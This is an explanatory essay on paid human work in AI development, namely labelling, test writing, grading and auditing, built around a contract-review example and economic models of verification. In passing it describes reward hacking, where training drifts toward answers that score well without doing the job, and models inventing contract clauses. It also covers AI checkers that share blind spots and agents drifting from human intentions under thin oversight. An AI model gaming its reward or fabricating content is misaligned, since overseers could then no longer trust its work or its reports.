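# Human work in AI development as systems advance: labelling data, writing hard questions, grading answers and auditing

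## Where people take part in building and checking an AI model

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models pay people to make some of the material a model learns from, write the questions that test it, grade its answers, and audit the finished model and the company that built it. Material that people are paid to produce for training or testing is called human data. Most of the models are large language models, programs that generate text and computer code one small piece at a time. The people range from hourly contractors to practising lawyers.

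As well as answering questions, a leading model of late 2026 can work as an agent. It takes a short instruction and a folder of files, opens the files, runs programs and returns a finished memo, spreadsheet or presentation. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a ranking of agents on legal work, the best model in November met 96% of the tasks' individual requirements, at under $11 and half an hour per task. But it met every requirement on only 27% of the tasks.

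Software already does part of each of the four jobs. As models improve, which steps will still need a person, and why? The reason affects how long people will keep a step. If they do it only because models do it badly, they will lose it when models get better. But better models may change much less where the result is worth little until someone independent has vouched for it, or where a person is still the cheapest way to check the work.

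### A contract to review

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, publishes a test task called *Review Counterparty Data Processing Agreement*. Such an agreement sets out what a supplier may do with the personal data a customer gives it. The model receives the agreement proposed by the supplier, Caravel, and four other files: the data-protection playbook of the customer, Greenleaf, which lists the terms Greenleaf will accept; the main contract between the companies; a summary of a report on Caravel's security controls; and an email from Greenleaf's privacy team. The model must return a memo identifying the problems. Suppose, for example, that the agreement gives Caravel ten days to report a data breach and the playbook allows two.

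The rubric for the task, a list of what a good answer must contain, has 46 criteria, and the memo gets credit only if it meets all of them. This rule explains most of the gap between 96% and 27%. If a model independently had a 0.963 probability of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 46 about 18% of the time. The completion rate has still risen quickly. In May 2026, Harvey reported that the best model then available completed 7.1% of its private tasks, on an earlier version of the test.

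### How a model learns to do the task

Training begins with pretraining, in which a program feeds the model a vast amount of text. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word in the text more probable. People wrote most of this text for other purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, as training data. Programs collect the material, remove duplicates and filter it.

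A model that has only been pretrained contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders. Given the Caravel agreement and asked to list its faults, such a model might well add another clause to the agreement instead.

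Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Lambert divides it into three methods: learning from demonstrations, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers mix and repeat these methods, and people contribute something different to each.

A person writes a demonstration, which is the answer that the model should have given, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account, and describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote answers to prompts (the requests that users type in), and at first they also had to write many of the prompts, because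 few customers were yet sending instructions to a language model. The resulting set covered about 13,000 prompts. In the contract example, the demonstration is a memo written by a lawyer that includes the ten-day clause, the two-day rule and a proposed redraft.

Writing good answers is slow, and Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than producing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this difference. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a numerical reward, and a program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. RLHF derives the reward from people's comparisons of answers, in three steps.

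1. A person ranks several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine at a time. Each ranking yields a preference label, a record of which answer is better, for every pair, so four answers give 6 labels and nine give 36.
2. A program trains a second model, the reward model, on these labels. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training fits the numbers so that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that the labeller would pick A about 73% of the time.
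3. The main model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a program trains the main model towards higher scores.

People ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for the second step. The third used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead. Its scores are imperfect, so a model trained hard on them will drift towards answers that score too highly. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing what was wanted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward as the model moved away from the version trained on demonstrations.

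The method worked very well for its time. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the labels carry less information than one would expect from their number. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group about 70% of the time. Labels also only compare answers, so if two memos both miss the ten-day clause, the lawyer still has to prefer one, and the model learns from that choice. Lambert explains that labels work best on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers who want to continue training need new ones. Models now supply some of these, but nobody outside the companies knows the proportion of human to AI preference data in the latest systems.

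With a verifiable reward, a program scores the answer instead of a person or an AI model, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. People do their work earlier, setting problems and writing or reviewing the checks. They are still needed because the checks can be faulty. Toolathlon tests AI models on office and data tasks, which programs grade by inspecting the finished files. People reviewed its prompts, correct answers and checking programs before its final release in June 2026, but Anthropic still found a few defective checks, including one that relied on a software repository that had since been renamed.

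A program can confirm that the Greenleaf memo exists and has the right file name, but it cannot easily check whether the memo explains the risk of a ten-day delay correctly. Developers therefore have a model grade such work against a rubric. The score then serves as a reward, though *Autorubric* (2026) notes that it lacks the certainty of a programmed check. In that paper's experiment, experts had curated an average of 7.44 criteria for each of 402 prompts, and an AI judge (a model that grades another model's output) scored 50 steps of training for about $12. The small model being trained improved from 0.756 to 0.795, but this probably overstates the gain, because the researchers picked the best of ten versions on the same prompts they used to measure it.

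Once the criteria exist, applying them takes very little work, and researchers have looked for ways to use less expert time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a procedure where experts grade a fixed number of outputs once. The developer turns their grades into a rubric, checks that it reproduces the experts' ranking, and brings the experts back from time to time to check whether it has drifted. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model also wrote the rubrics, working from reference answers in medicine and science, so those answers were the only link to expert judgement.

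### Four jobs on the same contract

The jobs differ in what they produce, and an error in each does its damage in a different place.

| Job | What the person produces | Who uses it | What an error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Demonstrations, preference labels and rubrics for training | The developer's training team | Training builds the error into the model |
| Question writing | Test tasks, each with an answer key or rubric | Anyone who compares models | Every model gets a wrong score on that task |
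| Grading | A verdict on one particular output | A training run, as a reward, or a benchmark, as a score | The model learns from a false reward, or its score misleads |
| Auditing | A finding on whether a claim about the model or developer holds | Regulators, customers, the developer's management | People trust a false claim or reject a true one |

One person may do several of these kinds of work in a week. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who spent six months at the AI company xAI. Khan corrected transcripts, which is labelling. Khan also reviewed generated videos for errors and traced how the chatbot Grok had arrived at false statements, which is closer to grading.

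For the Caravel agreement, a lawyer does the labelling by writing the model memo and then its rubric. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 182 legal and financial professionals did this for a public set of test questions, and a rubric for training takes the same form. Each criterion covers one point, has a true-or-false answer and contains everything the grader needs. "The memo states that the agreement allows ten days for notice of a breach and that the playbook allows two" would meet that standard, but "The memo deals properly with breach notification" would not. The lawyer gives each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant statute. In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited the work, and an independent expert then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

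The second lawyer writes a test case and tries to make the model fail. The lawyer might move the ten-day period into a schedule at the back of the agreement and put the stricter limit only in the privacy team's email. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes how Harvey built more than 1,200 tasks by breaking real client matters into the pieces that a junior lawyer would receive. One task, on a company takeover, has nine legal issues planted among the files and 57 criteria for checking whether the model finds them. Software helped generate the documents and scenarios, but the answer key is harder to delegate because it can depend on what a particular organisation has decided. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks contracts against company policy, was tested against 475 yes-or-no decisions that a company's own legal and business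 staff had made or verified.

Mistakes are easy to make when writing a test, and leaving them in can distort the results. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its 120 private tasks. When a task requires a model to meet every criterion, a single unsolvable one makes every model fail.

A third lawyer grades the memo that the model produced. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes how practising lawyers do this kind of grading. One compares each sentence of an answer with the relevant part of the contract, searches the contract for keywords to check for omissions, and then scrolls through the whole document again. AI judges now do most grading against rubrics. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues compared models' grading with experts' on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1's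 agreement with the experts was 0.605, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.589.

That result covers criteria that an expert had already written down. A grader using such a list can pass a memo that makes all the right points but also contains an invented clause. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore gives no credit for a task if the work contains a serious fabrication. Among its fifteen leading entries, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of the criteria, 96.0%, but averaged 1.68 serious fabrications per task and finished tenth. The winner, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria and averaged 0.03 serious fabrications per task.

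The auditor comes last and examines claims. Suppose Greenleaf's lawyers want to know how far to trust Claude Opus 5 with their contracts. Anthropic reports that the model fully completed 23.6% of Harvey's public tasks in Anthropic's own tests and 11.7% of the private tasks in Harvey's tests. An auditor would want to know why the second figure is half the first. The public tasks may have been in the model's training data, but the model met almost the same share of individual criteria on both sets (93.7% and 94.1%), which is some evidence against this. Anthropic also used its own version of the testing software, which had fewer tools, and the private tasks may be harder to complete without a mistake.

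Anthropic ran most of the tests of Claude Opus 5 in-house, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute ran some others. Anthropic concluded that the model poses a "very low" alignment risk, which is roughly the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions in ways that do serious harm. The evidence includes a review of training data, monitoring of the model's use inside the company and analysis of its internal workings. Outside auditors can check this evidence only if Anthropic gives them access to it.

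## How to judge whether a task will stay with people

A lawyer might read the Caravel memo before Greenleaf receives it because the model still overlooks clauses, or because Greenleaf wants a lawyer's name on the advice. The work looks the same in both cases, so the first question is why a person does it. The reason may differ between steps of the same task, so it also helps to consider each step separately. Someone who grades memos, for example, searches the contract, applies the rubric, settles doubtful cases and signs the result.

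### Four reasons for keeping a person

Four reasons cover most cases, and each would end in a different way.

| Reason | Example from the Caravel contract | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The person is better or cheaper | A lawyer finds a term in a schedule that the model overlooked | The model matches the person's quality at a lower total cost, including the cost of checking it |
| The person has information that the model lacks | Greenleaf's privacy officer knows how much delay the company will tolerate from this supplier | Someone records the information, or the model predicts it well enough |
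| The check must be independent | A lawyer who had no part in the memo compares it with the contract | Another checker turns out to make different errors and to have no stake in the result |
| Someone must answer for the result | A partner in the law firm signs the advice and faces a claim if it is wrong | The law and the customer accept a company's or an insurer's guarantee instead |

People's advantage in skill can disappear quickly. In late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models overtook the specialists within about a year. An advantage in price is harder to judge. The paper points out that the common claim that models do professional work a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people includes only the cost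 of running the model, and leaves out the cost of specifying the work, checking it and fitting it into everything else.

Those omitted costs can make up most of the total. Suppose a lawyer would take five hours to write the Caravel memo, at $200 an hour. A model drafts it for $11, but a lawyer needs two hours to check the draft. In the Vals AI ranking, the best agent failed at least one requirement on 73% of tasks, so suppose 73% of drafts need another hour and a half of repairs. The average cost is then $11 + $400 + 0.73 × $300, or $630. The firm saves $370 by having the model write the draft, and 98% of the remaining cost is for a lawyer's time.

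Keeping a person as a precaution can also make the work worse. In the experiments that Margondai and colleagues review, a person and an AI system working together often did worse than the better of the two working alone. Most of the experiments used much simpler systems than today's, so the size of the effect may well have changed, but a reviewer who overrules correct answers still does harm.

A model may lack information because nobody has given it access, which is easy to fix, for example by connecting it to the Greenleaf privacy team's email. Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, takes longer to capture, although experts' corrections gradually record some of it. Preferences are harder still, because Greenleaf may not know how much delay it will accept until someone asks. A model might predict the answer, but the choice is still Greenleaf's. People could keep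 making such choices for a very long time without getting much work from them, since answering a question takes minutes and reviewing a contract takes hours.

Independence matters because a check adds little if the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. A checker may also gain from passing bad work. People can have both problems too. A reviewer who reads the model's summary before the contract may repeat the summary's mistakes, and one whose income depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. An AI checker from another company might make quite different mistakes, but someone still chooses it, pays for it and decides what to do with its findings.

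The need for someone to take responsibility has little to do with how capable a model is. A client can sue a law firm and a regulator can take away a lawyer's licence, but neither can do anything comparable to a model, so a person has to answer for the result, even if that person hasn't read it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect software companies to compete on their ability to insure their agents' work, so that a customer buying a legal memo, for example, would also get a promise of compensation. One company could then answer for thousands of memos and have people check only some of them. If the law requires a named professional to take responsibility, that person will be needed until the law changes.

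The first question about a step is whether anyone would still pay a person to do it if a model were as good and as cheap and had seen the same files. If so, the next questions are whether a checker from an unconnected company would do instead, and whether an insurer's guarantee would. If neither would, the step will probably stay with people. How many people it employs is a separate question that depends on how often the step is worth doing.

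### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself when

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

The catch rate is the proportion of errors that the checker finds, and the loss is what finding an error in time would save. Suppose that 5% of memos contain a serious error, a reviewer catches 80% of these, each missed error costs $1,000, and a review costs $25. A review then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better model reduces the error rate to 1%, the same review saves only $8 and is no longer worth doing. Reviewing breaks even at an error rate of just over 3%.

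But some contracts matter more than others. Suppose an error would cost $10,000 in a tenth of the memos. Reviewing one of these is still worth $80 at an error rate of 1%, so the firm keeps reviewing them and stops reviewing the rest. Cheaper drafting may also bring in more work. If the firm used to produce and review 1,000 memos a month and now produces 20,000, it reviews 2,000 of them, which doubles the reviewers' hours even though a person now reviews only a tenth of the memos.

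Now the firm adds an AI checker that catches 90% of errors before a person sees the memo, so one memo in a thousand still contains an error. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so suppose the reviewer catches half of them instead of 80%. For a memo with $10,000 at stake, the human review is now worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5. Even a perfect reviewer would add only $10, so the firm should stop the reviews.

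When the stakes are higher, the value of a human reviewer depends on how many of the errors missed by the AI checker they catch. A reviewer who catches half of these errors is worth paying $25 once the loss exceeds $50,000, but for one who catches only a tenth, the loss must exceed $250,000. The reviewer's overall catch rate is not enough to judge this, because a person who finds 80% of all errors might find almost exactly the ones that the AI checker finds too. To measure what reviewers add, a firm could plant 1,000 known errors in old memos, run the AI checker, and give reviewers the memos whose errors it missed, mixed with clean ones. However, errors people invent may be unlike those that models make.

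The firm also needs to check memos to learn its error rate. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to examine roughly 1,500 memos chosen at random. That number is about the same whether the firm produces 20,000 memos or 20 million. Some checking is therefore worth paying for even when no single check is worth its cost, but the amount needed does not grow with the amount of work that models do. The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss errors: if they catch only 80%, they would report a true rate of 1% as 0.8%.

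### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues ask what happens when a whole economy faces this choice. They argue that AI is lowering the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, so the supply of human checking will limit how much useful work AI can do. In their view, whether software can take over a task depends on whether anyone can measure success at it, not on how much skill or education it takes. Wu (2026) reduces this to the slogan "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized" in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*.

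In the paper's equations, i stands for any one task. The cost to automate it is

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i is the task's information entropy, or how many hard-to-measure things determine the right answer. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is knowledge that companies keep to themselves, including the records experts create when they check work. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate.

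The cost for a person to verify the result is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the expert's wage and S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience. The feedback latency, t_fb(i), is the time it takes to learn whether the work was right. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. Catalini and colleagues include the whole wait in the cost of a check because someone is responsible for the error until it is discovered. Experience reduces this cost, but experienced people also charge more. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much, and each check costs 41% more.

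A company automates a task if c_A(i) is below the wage it would otherwise pay. People can afford to verify the task if c_H(i) is below B, the verification budget, which is the most that anyone will pay to check it. Four quantities follow:

- Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of all tasks that are cheap enough to automate.
- Human measurability, m_H, is the share that people can afford to verify.
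- The verifiable share, s_v, is the share that meets both conditions.
- The measurability gap, Δm, is m_A − m_H.

If an economy has 100 tasks, of which 70 are cheap enough to automate, 50 are affordable to verify and 30 are both, then m_A is 0.7, m_H is 0.5, s_v is 0.3 and the gap (m_A − m_H) is 0.2. But agents can do 40 tasks that nobody can afford to check, twice as many as the 20 implied by the gap, because the gap also subtracts the 20 tasks that people can verify but agents cannot yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use m_A − s_v for the amount of unverified work. If computing becomes so cheap that agents can do all 100 tasks, and 50 are still affordable to verify, both measures will be 0.5.

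Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Computing power can grow very fast, but experience accumulates slowly, and may shrink if juniors no longer do the routine work that trained them. Companies may still deploy agents whose work is too expensive to check, because the size of B depends on who bears the loss. In the earlier example, a review that prevents $40 of losses is worth only $8 to a firm that would pay a fifth of the damage, so the firm skips it and other people bear most of the cost. Catalini and colleagues predict that experts will concentrate where errors are expensive for whoever deployed the AI, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Even there, experts will check only samples, because their hours cannot grow as fast as the agents' output.

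This prediction about where experts will work seems sound, and it rests on little more than the arithmetic of a single check. The larger claim, that human verification will remain the limit on growth, is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues define human steering and checking as the parts of a task that nobody can yet measure. If a check becomes measurable, as when a program tests code, they reclassify it as execution, which agents can do. Whatever remains in the human category therefore needs a person, even if very little remains. By this definition, the rubric grading that AI judges have taken over no longer counts as verification. A fairer test would fix a list of checks now, such as everything a lawyer does to check a contract memo, and record how many hours people spend on them each year.

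The production formula has a similar problem. Catalini and colleagues combine human steering and checking, L_nm, with measurable work, L_m, to get effective labour:

L_E = L_nm^(1−α) × L_m^α, with L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

T_m is the time that people spend on measurable work, L_a is the labour of agents, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If L_nm is zero, effective labour is zero, no matter how many agents there are. In a competitive market, the people who steer and check would also earn a fixed share of labour's total income, 1 − α, however productive the agents became. Catalini and colleagues reasonably present the formula as a tractable starting point, but it assumes that people remain essential, so it cannot be evidence that they will.

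Their formula also seems to overstate the cost of checking work with slow feedback. A law partner can take responsibility for hundreds of memos at once, so waiting five years to learn whether one was right does not cost five years of the partner's pay. An insurer can pool the risk of many thousands.

### Whether AI can do the checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that having AI check AI can create an illusion of closing the gap. In their model, with AI checking available, a check costs whichever is lower, the expert's cost or ξ/K_C, where ξ reflects how hard the check is for an AI system and K_C is computing power. As computing power grows, AI checking becomes affordable for almost everything, and the verifiable share appears to rise. But if the checker resembles the AI that did the work, it will miss many of that AI's mistakes, and companies will become more confident even though they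 are no safer.

To represent the danger, they use an equation for alignment, τ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely agents' behaviour matches what people intend:

rate of change of τ = (1 − τ) × T_nm − τ × η × Δm

T_nm is the human time spent on steering and checking, and η measures how quickly agents drift from people's intentions when the gap, Δm, is positive. AI checking multiplies η by κ, a penalty for shared errors. Catalini and colleagues assume that κ is much greater than 1, and the warning depends on that assumption because AI checking also narrows the gap, at least as companies measure it. If it reduced Δm from 0.4 to 0.1, a κ of 4 would exactly cancel the benefit. With a lower κ and the same amount of human checking, alignment would improve.

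Models plausibly share blind spots, because they learn from overlapping collections of text and developers train some of them on the output of others. An AI checker might accept an invented clause for the same reason that the first model invented it. But two models need not share all their faults, and a second pass may catch slips that a model makes only occasionally. People and models can also share blind spots, as when both overlook a ten-day limit in a schedule at the back of a contract. Shared blind spots matter little for some work, such as mathematical proofs, which Catalini and colleagues treat as easy to verify because people can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the system found it.

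To settle whether a task will stay with people, we need to know how much the errors that AI checkers miss overlap with those that people miss. Agreement between graders is a poor substitute. For instance, we can't tell from GPT-4.1's agreement with experts on PRBench which faults both missed.

Human review would be worth more if the AI checker tended to miss the same errors that the drafting model makes. In the earlier example of memos with $10,000 at stake, the checker might catch 90% of errors in a trial but only 40% of those the drafting model actually makes. If a reviewer caught half of the remaining errors, the review would be worth $30, again more than it costs. Before a firm removes its reviewers, it should therefore test the AI checker on real mistakes by the model whose work it will check.

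### What might be left for people to do

Forecasts of human work as a whole differ mainly because they start from different premises. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when people moved from manual work to operating, monitoring and repairing machines. They assume that organisations adopt new technology slowly because they have to change how they work. They also assume that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, which gives companies a reason to keep people in charge.

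Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. Narayanan notes in slides that, early on, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Margondai and colleagues cite surveys in which 21% of American workers said by late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year before. They see the move towards specifying and checking in experiments, but barely at all in labour-market data.

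The comparison with the Industrial Revolution may also fail. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what people will have left once machines replace brain power as well. Control may depend more on authority than on ability, since a company's owner can give orders to people who are much better at their jobs, but exercising authority takes few hours of work and would not keep many people employed. The disagreement is smaller over the next decade. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

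The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb expect human judgement to become more valuable. Catalini and colleagues describe the three economists' work as dividing judgement into noticing where something could be improved and knowing which action is best in each situation. AI replaces the effort of carrying out the improvement, so judgement becomes the scarce part. The argument relies on a "flexibility gap", meaning that machines have to use judgement that someone fixed in advance, while people can adapt. The main objection is that this gap may close. Catalini and colleagues argue that agents will learn to find opportunities by trying many combinations, and to choose actions by simulating the results. They think checking will stay scarce for longer, because a manager who can recognise one good memo still does not have time to judge the work of a hundred agents, but this argument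 holds only while AI cannot do the judging.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, comes to a starker conclusion. Restrepo represents the amount of any type of work, ω, as

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

L is human labour, Q is computing power, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. This α is unrelated to the α in the production formula above. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work, which means that enough computing power could do it, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

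Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy cannot keep growing unless its bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests this work might include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Growth can continue without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and the work of judges. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded. Its value would rise until it was worth using computers to do it, so software eventually takes over every bottleneck. People may keep some supplementary work because automating it is not worth the computing power required.

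People would still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If replacing an hour of an auditor's work took 500 units of computing at 10 cents each, the auditor could earn at most $50 an hour, however rich the economy became. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, while labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

That limit may be far away. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On these estimates, eight billion people have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would match people in 13 to 23 years, and even then labour could receive up to half of all income. Software could take over particular jobs much sooner.

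Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, point out that people value some work because a person does it. Spectators want to watch human athletes, and no amount of computing would replace them. But they add that this may not preserve labour's importance, since the economy can grow without limit as long as software can do enough of the other work. Their more serious doubts are about who benefits and about timing. Workers might gain if the economy went from no automation to full automation, but still lose if it started from today's partial automation. And many tasks that software could do are still cheaper to give to people. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that this would remain true of some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

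*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the premise that α, the amount of computing needed to replace people in a task, is finite for all work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with physical skills that people find easy. If no amount of computing could replace people in an essential physical task, people would keep that task. If the supply of computing has a ceiling, people could also keep a task that needs a large but finite amount.

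Catalini and colleagues reply to Restrepo that people will be missed, because agents without human oversight use up resources to produce work that only looks valuable. In Restrepo's terms, they treat some checking as a bottleneck that computing cannot replace. On Restrepo's premises, software would take over this bottleneck too. Who is right depends on what the check is for. If a person is there to catch errors, then with enough investment, computing may eventually do this equally well. If the law requires a human signature, computing cannot supply it, but signing may take only a few seconds.

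## Labelling data and making training material

In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where companies paid strangers to do small tasks that computers did badly. Kauffman (2026), a former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people once had accounts there. They answered surveys, moderated content and labelled data for AI. Much of the labelling was simple work, such as drawing a box around a car or choosing the more useful of two search results.

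Models learned to label images from labels that people made. *Segment Anything* (2023), by Kirillov and colleagues at Meta, describes how annotators outlined objects in photographs with a model's help while the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on the results. The time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. After people had worked on about 10 million outlines, the model drew the rest alone, which was 99.1% of the project's 1.1 billion.

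The remaining mistakes in models' text became harder to see, so developers needed more specialised people to find them. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers in 2022 mostly needed good English and attention to detail. In early 2024, when developers were teaching chatbots to program, the labelling company Scale AI asked a young recruitment company called Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*. By October 2025, Mercor was publishing tests based on work that takes a banker, consultant, lawyer or doctor between one and eight hours. Each task had an average of 29 grading criteria.

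### A project from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants 500 new contract-review tasks, similar to the Caravel one, to train its next model. It first runs its current model on a few dozen contracts and has lawyers sort the failures. The model might skip schedules, for example, or treat every departure from the playbook as equally serious. The specification then sets how many tasks should target each fault, which countries' law applies, what files to include and who is qualified to write a task. A model can group the failures and draft the instructions, but the developer still has to choose how cautious its product should be.

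The difficulty has to suit the model too. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and a program makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. When attempts simply pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all get the same score is

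p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 66% when p is 0.95. Tasks therefore become less useful for training as a model improves, and a developer that wants to keep training needs harder ones, whether people or models write them.

Software does much of the recruiting. According to Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, Mercor's applicants have a 20-minute video interview with an AI agent about their résumé and field. Some also do a written exercise in judging AI answers, and Mercor reuses the results for later projects. An interview mainly shows how well applicants talk about their field, so a careful client would also set a trial task and compare the result with work it already trusts.

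The client also has to watch for contributors who submit a model's work as their own, because the client would then be paying human rates for AI labels. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33% and 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a summarising task.

Next, a lawyer builds the task. Real contracts would be the most realistic, but they are usually confidential. Most of Mercor's contractors used to work in secretive businesses such as law firms and investment banks, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Mercor tells them not to upload documents from those jobs, but its chief executive, Brendan Foody, admits that some might. It is safer to write a contract between invented companies. A model can write forty pages of ordinary clauses, and the lawyer decides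 where to put the ten-day notice period and why it matters.

The lawyer then runs the developer's model on the task. If the model succeeds every time, the lawyer needs to make the task harder in a way that resembles legal work. For example, it is fair to move a term into a schedule. Hiding the term behind a typing error would probably teach the model the wrong lesson.

The ideal answer is a finished memo. Editing a model's draft is much quicker than writing the memo from scratch, but the lawyer should list the contract's problems before reading the draft, to avoid missing the ones it left out.

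The rubric turns the memo into a score. A simple rule is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a memo earns 10 points for reporting the conflict over notice periods, 6 for a sound redraft and 4 for treating the issue as a priority, and loses 10 for inventing a clause. A memo that only reports the conflict scores 10/20, or 0.5. One that adds a sound redraft but invents a clause scores 6/20, or 0.3. If the penalty were only 2 points, the second memo would score 0.7, and training would favour it despite the invented clause.

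A mistake like this can lead to reward hacking. Before submitting the rubric, the lawyer should therefore use it to grade several memos, including a long one that lists every conceivable problem, and check that better memos score higher. A model can draft the criteria from the ideal memo and do the trial grading. The lawyer adds any missing criteria and sets the weights.

Software can first flag criteria that are duplicated, vague or unsupported by the files. A second lawyer then does the task from the files alone before opening the first lawyer's answer. If the lawyers disagree, they need to find out why. If one of them missed a clause, they correct the answer. If the playbook is ambiguous, they rewrite it. If both views are defensible, a third lawyer can change the rubric to accept either or drop the criterion. Majority voting works for drawing boxes around cars in images, but it is dangerous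 here because the lawyer in the minority may be the only one who read the schedule.

Finally, the client decides whether to accept the batch. Programs check that the files open and that the AI judge gives the same memo the same score each time, and the client's own lawyers examine a random sample. If they find no faults in 30 tasks, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the tasks are faulty. The most informative check is to train a small model on part of the batch and see whether it gets better at handling other contracts.

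### Choosing what to pay for

The developer could have bought something other than rubrics. Mercor paid its experts an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research, and contractors receive about two-thirds of what its clients pay. This implies that clients paid roughly $125 an hour. The table uses that price with working times that are invented but plausible.

| Material | Illustrative cost | Worth buying when |
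|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | $625 for a memo that takes five hours | The model can't yet do the task, or has to learn a particular format |
| Preference label | $42 for a comparison that takes 20 minutes | People recognise a better answer but can't list in advance what makes it better |
| Rubric | $375 for a task that takes three hours | Experts can list what a good answer needs, and the model will attempt the task many times |
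| Training environment | $50,000 to build, plus the cost of each task | The model has to act over many steps, and software can inspect the result |

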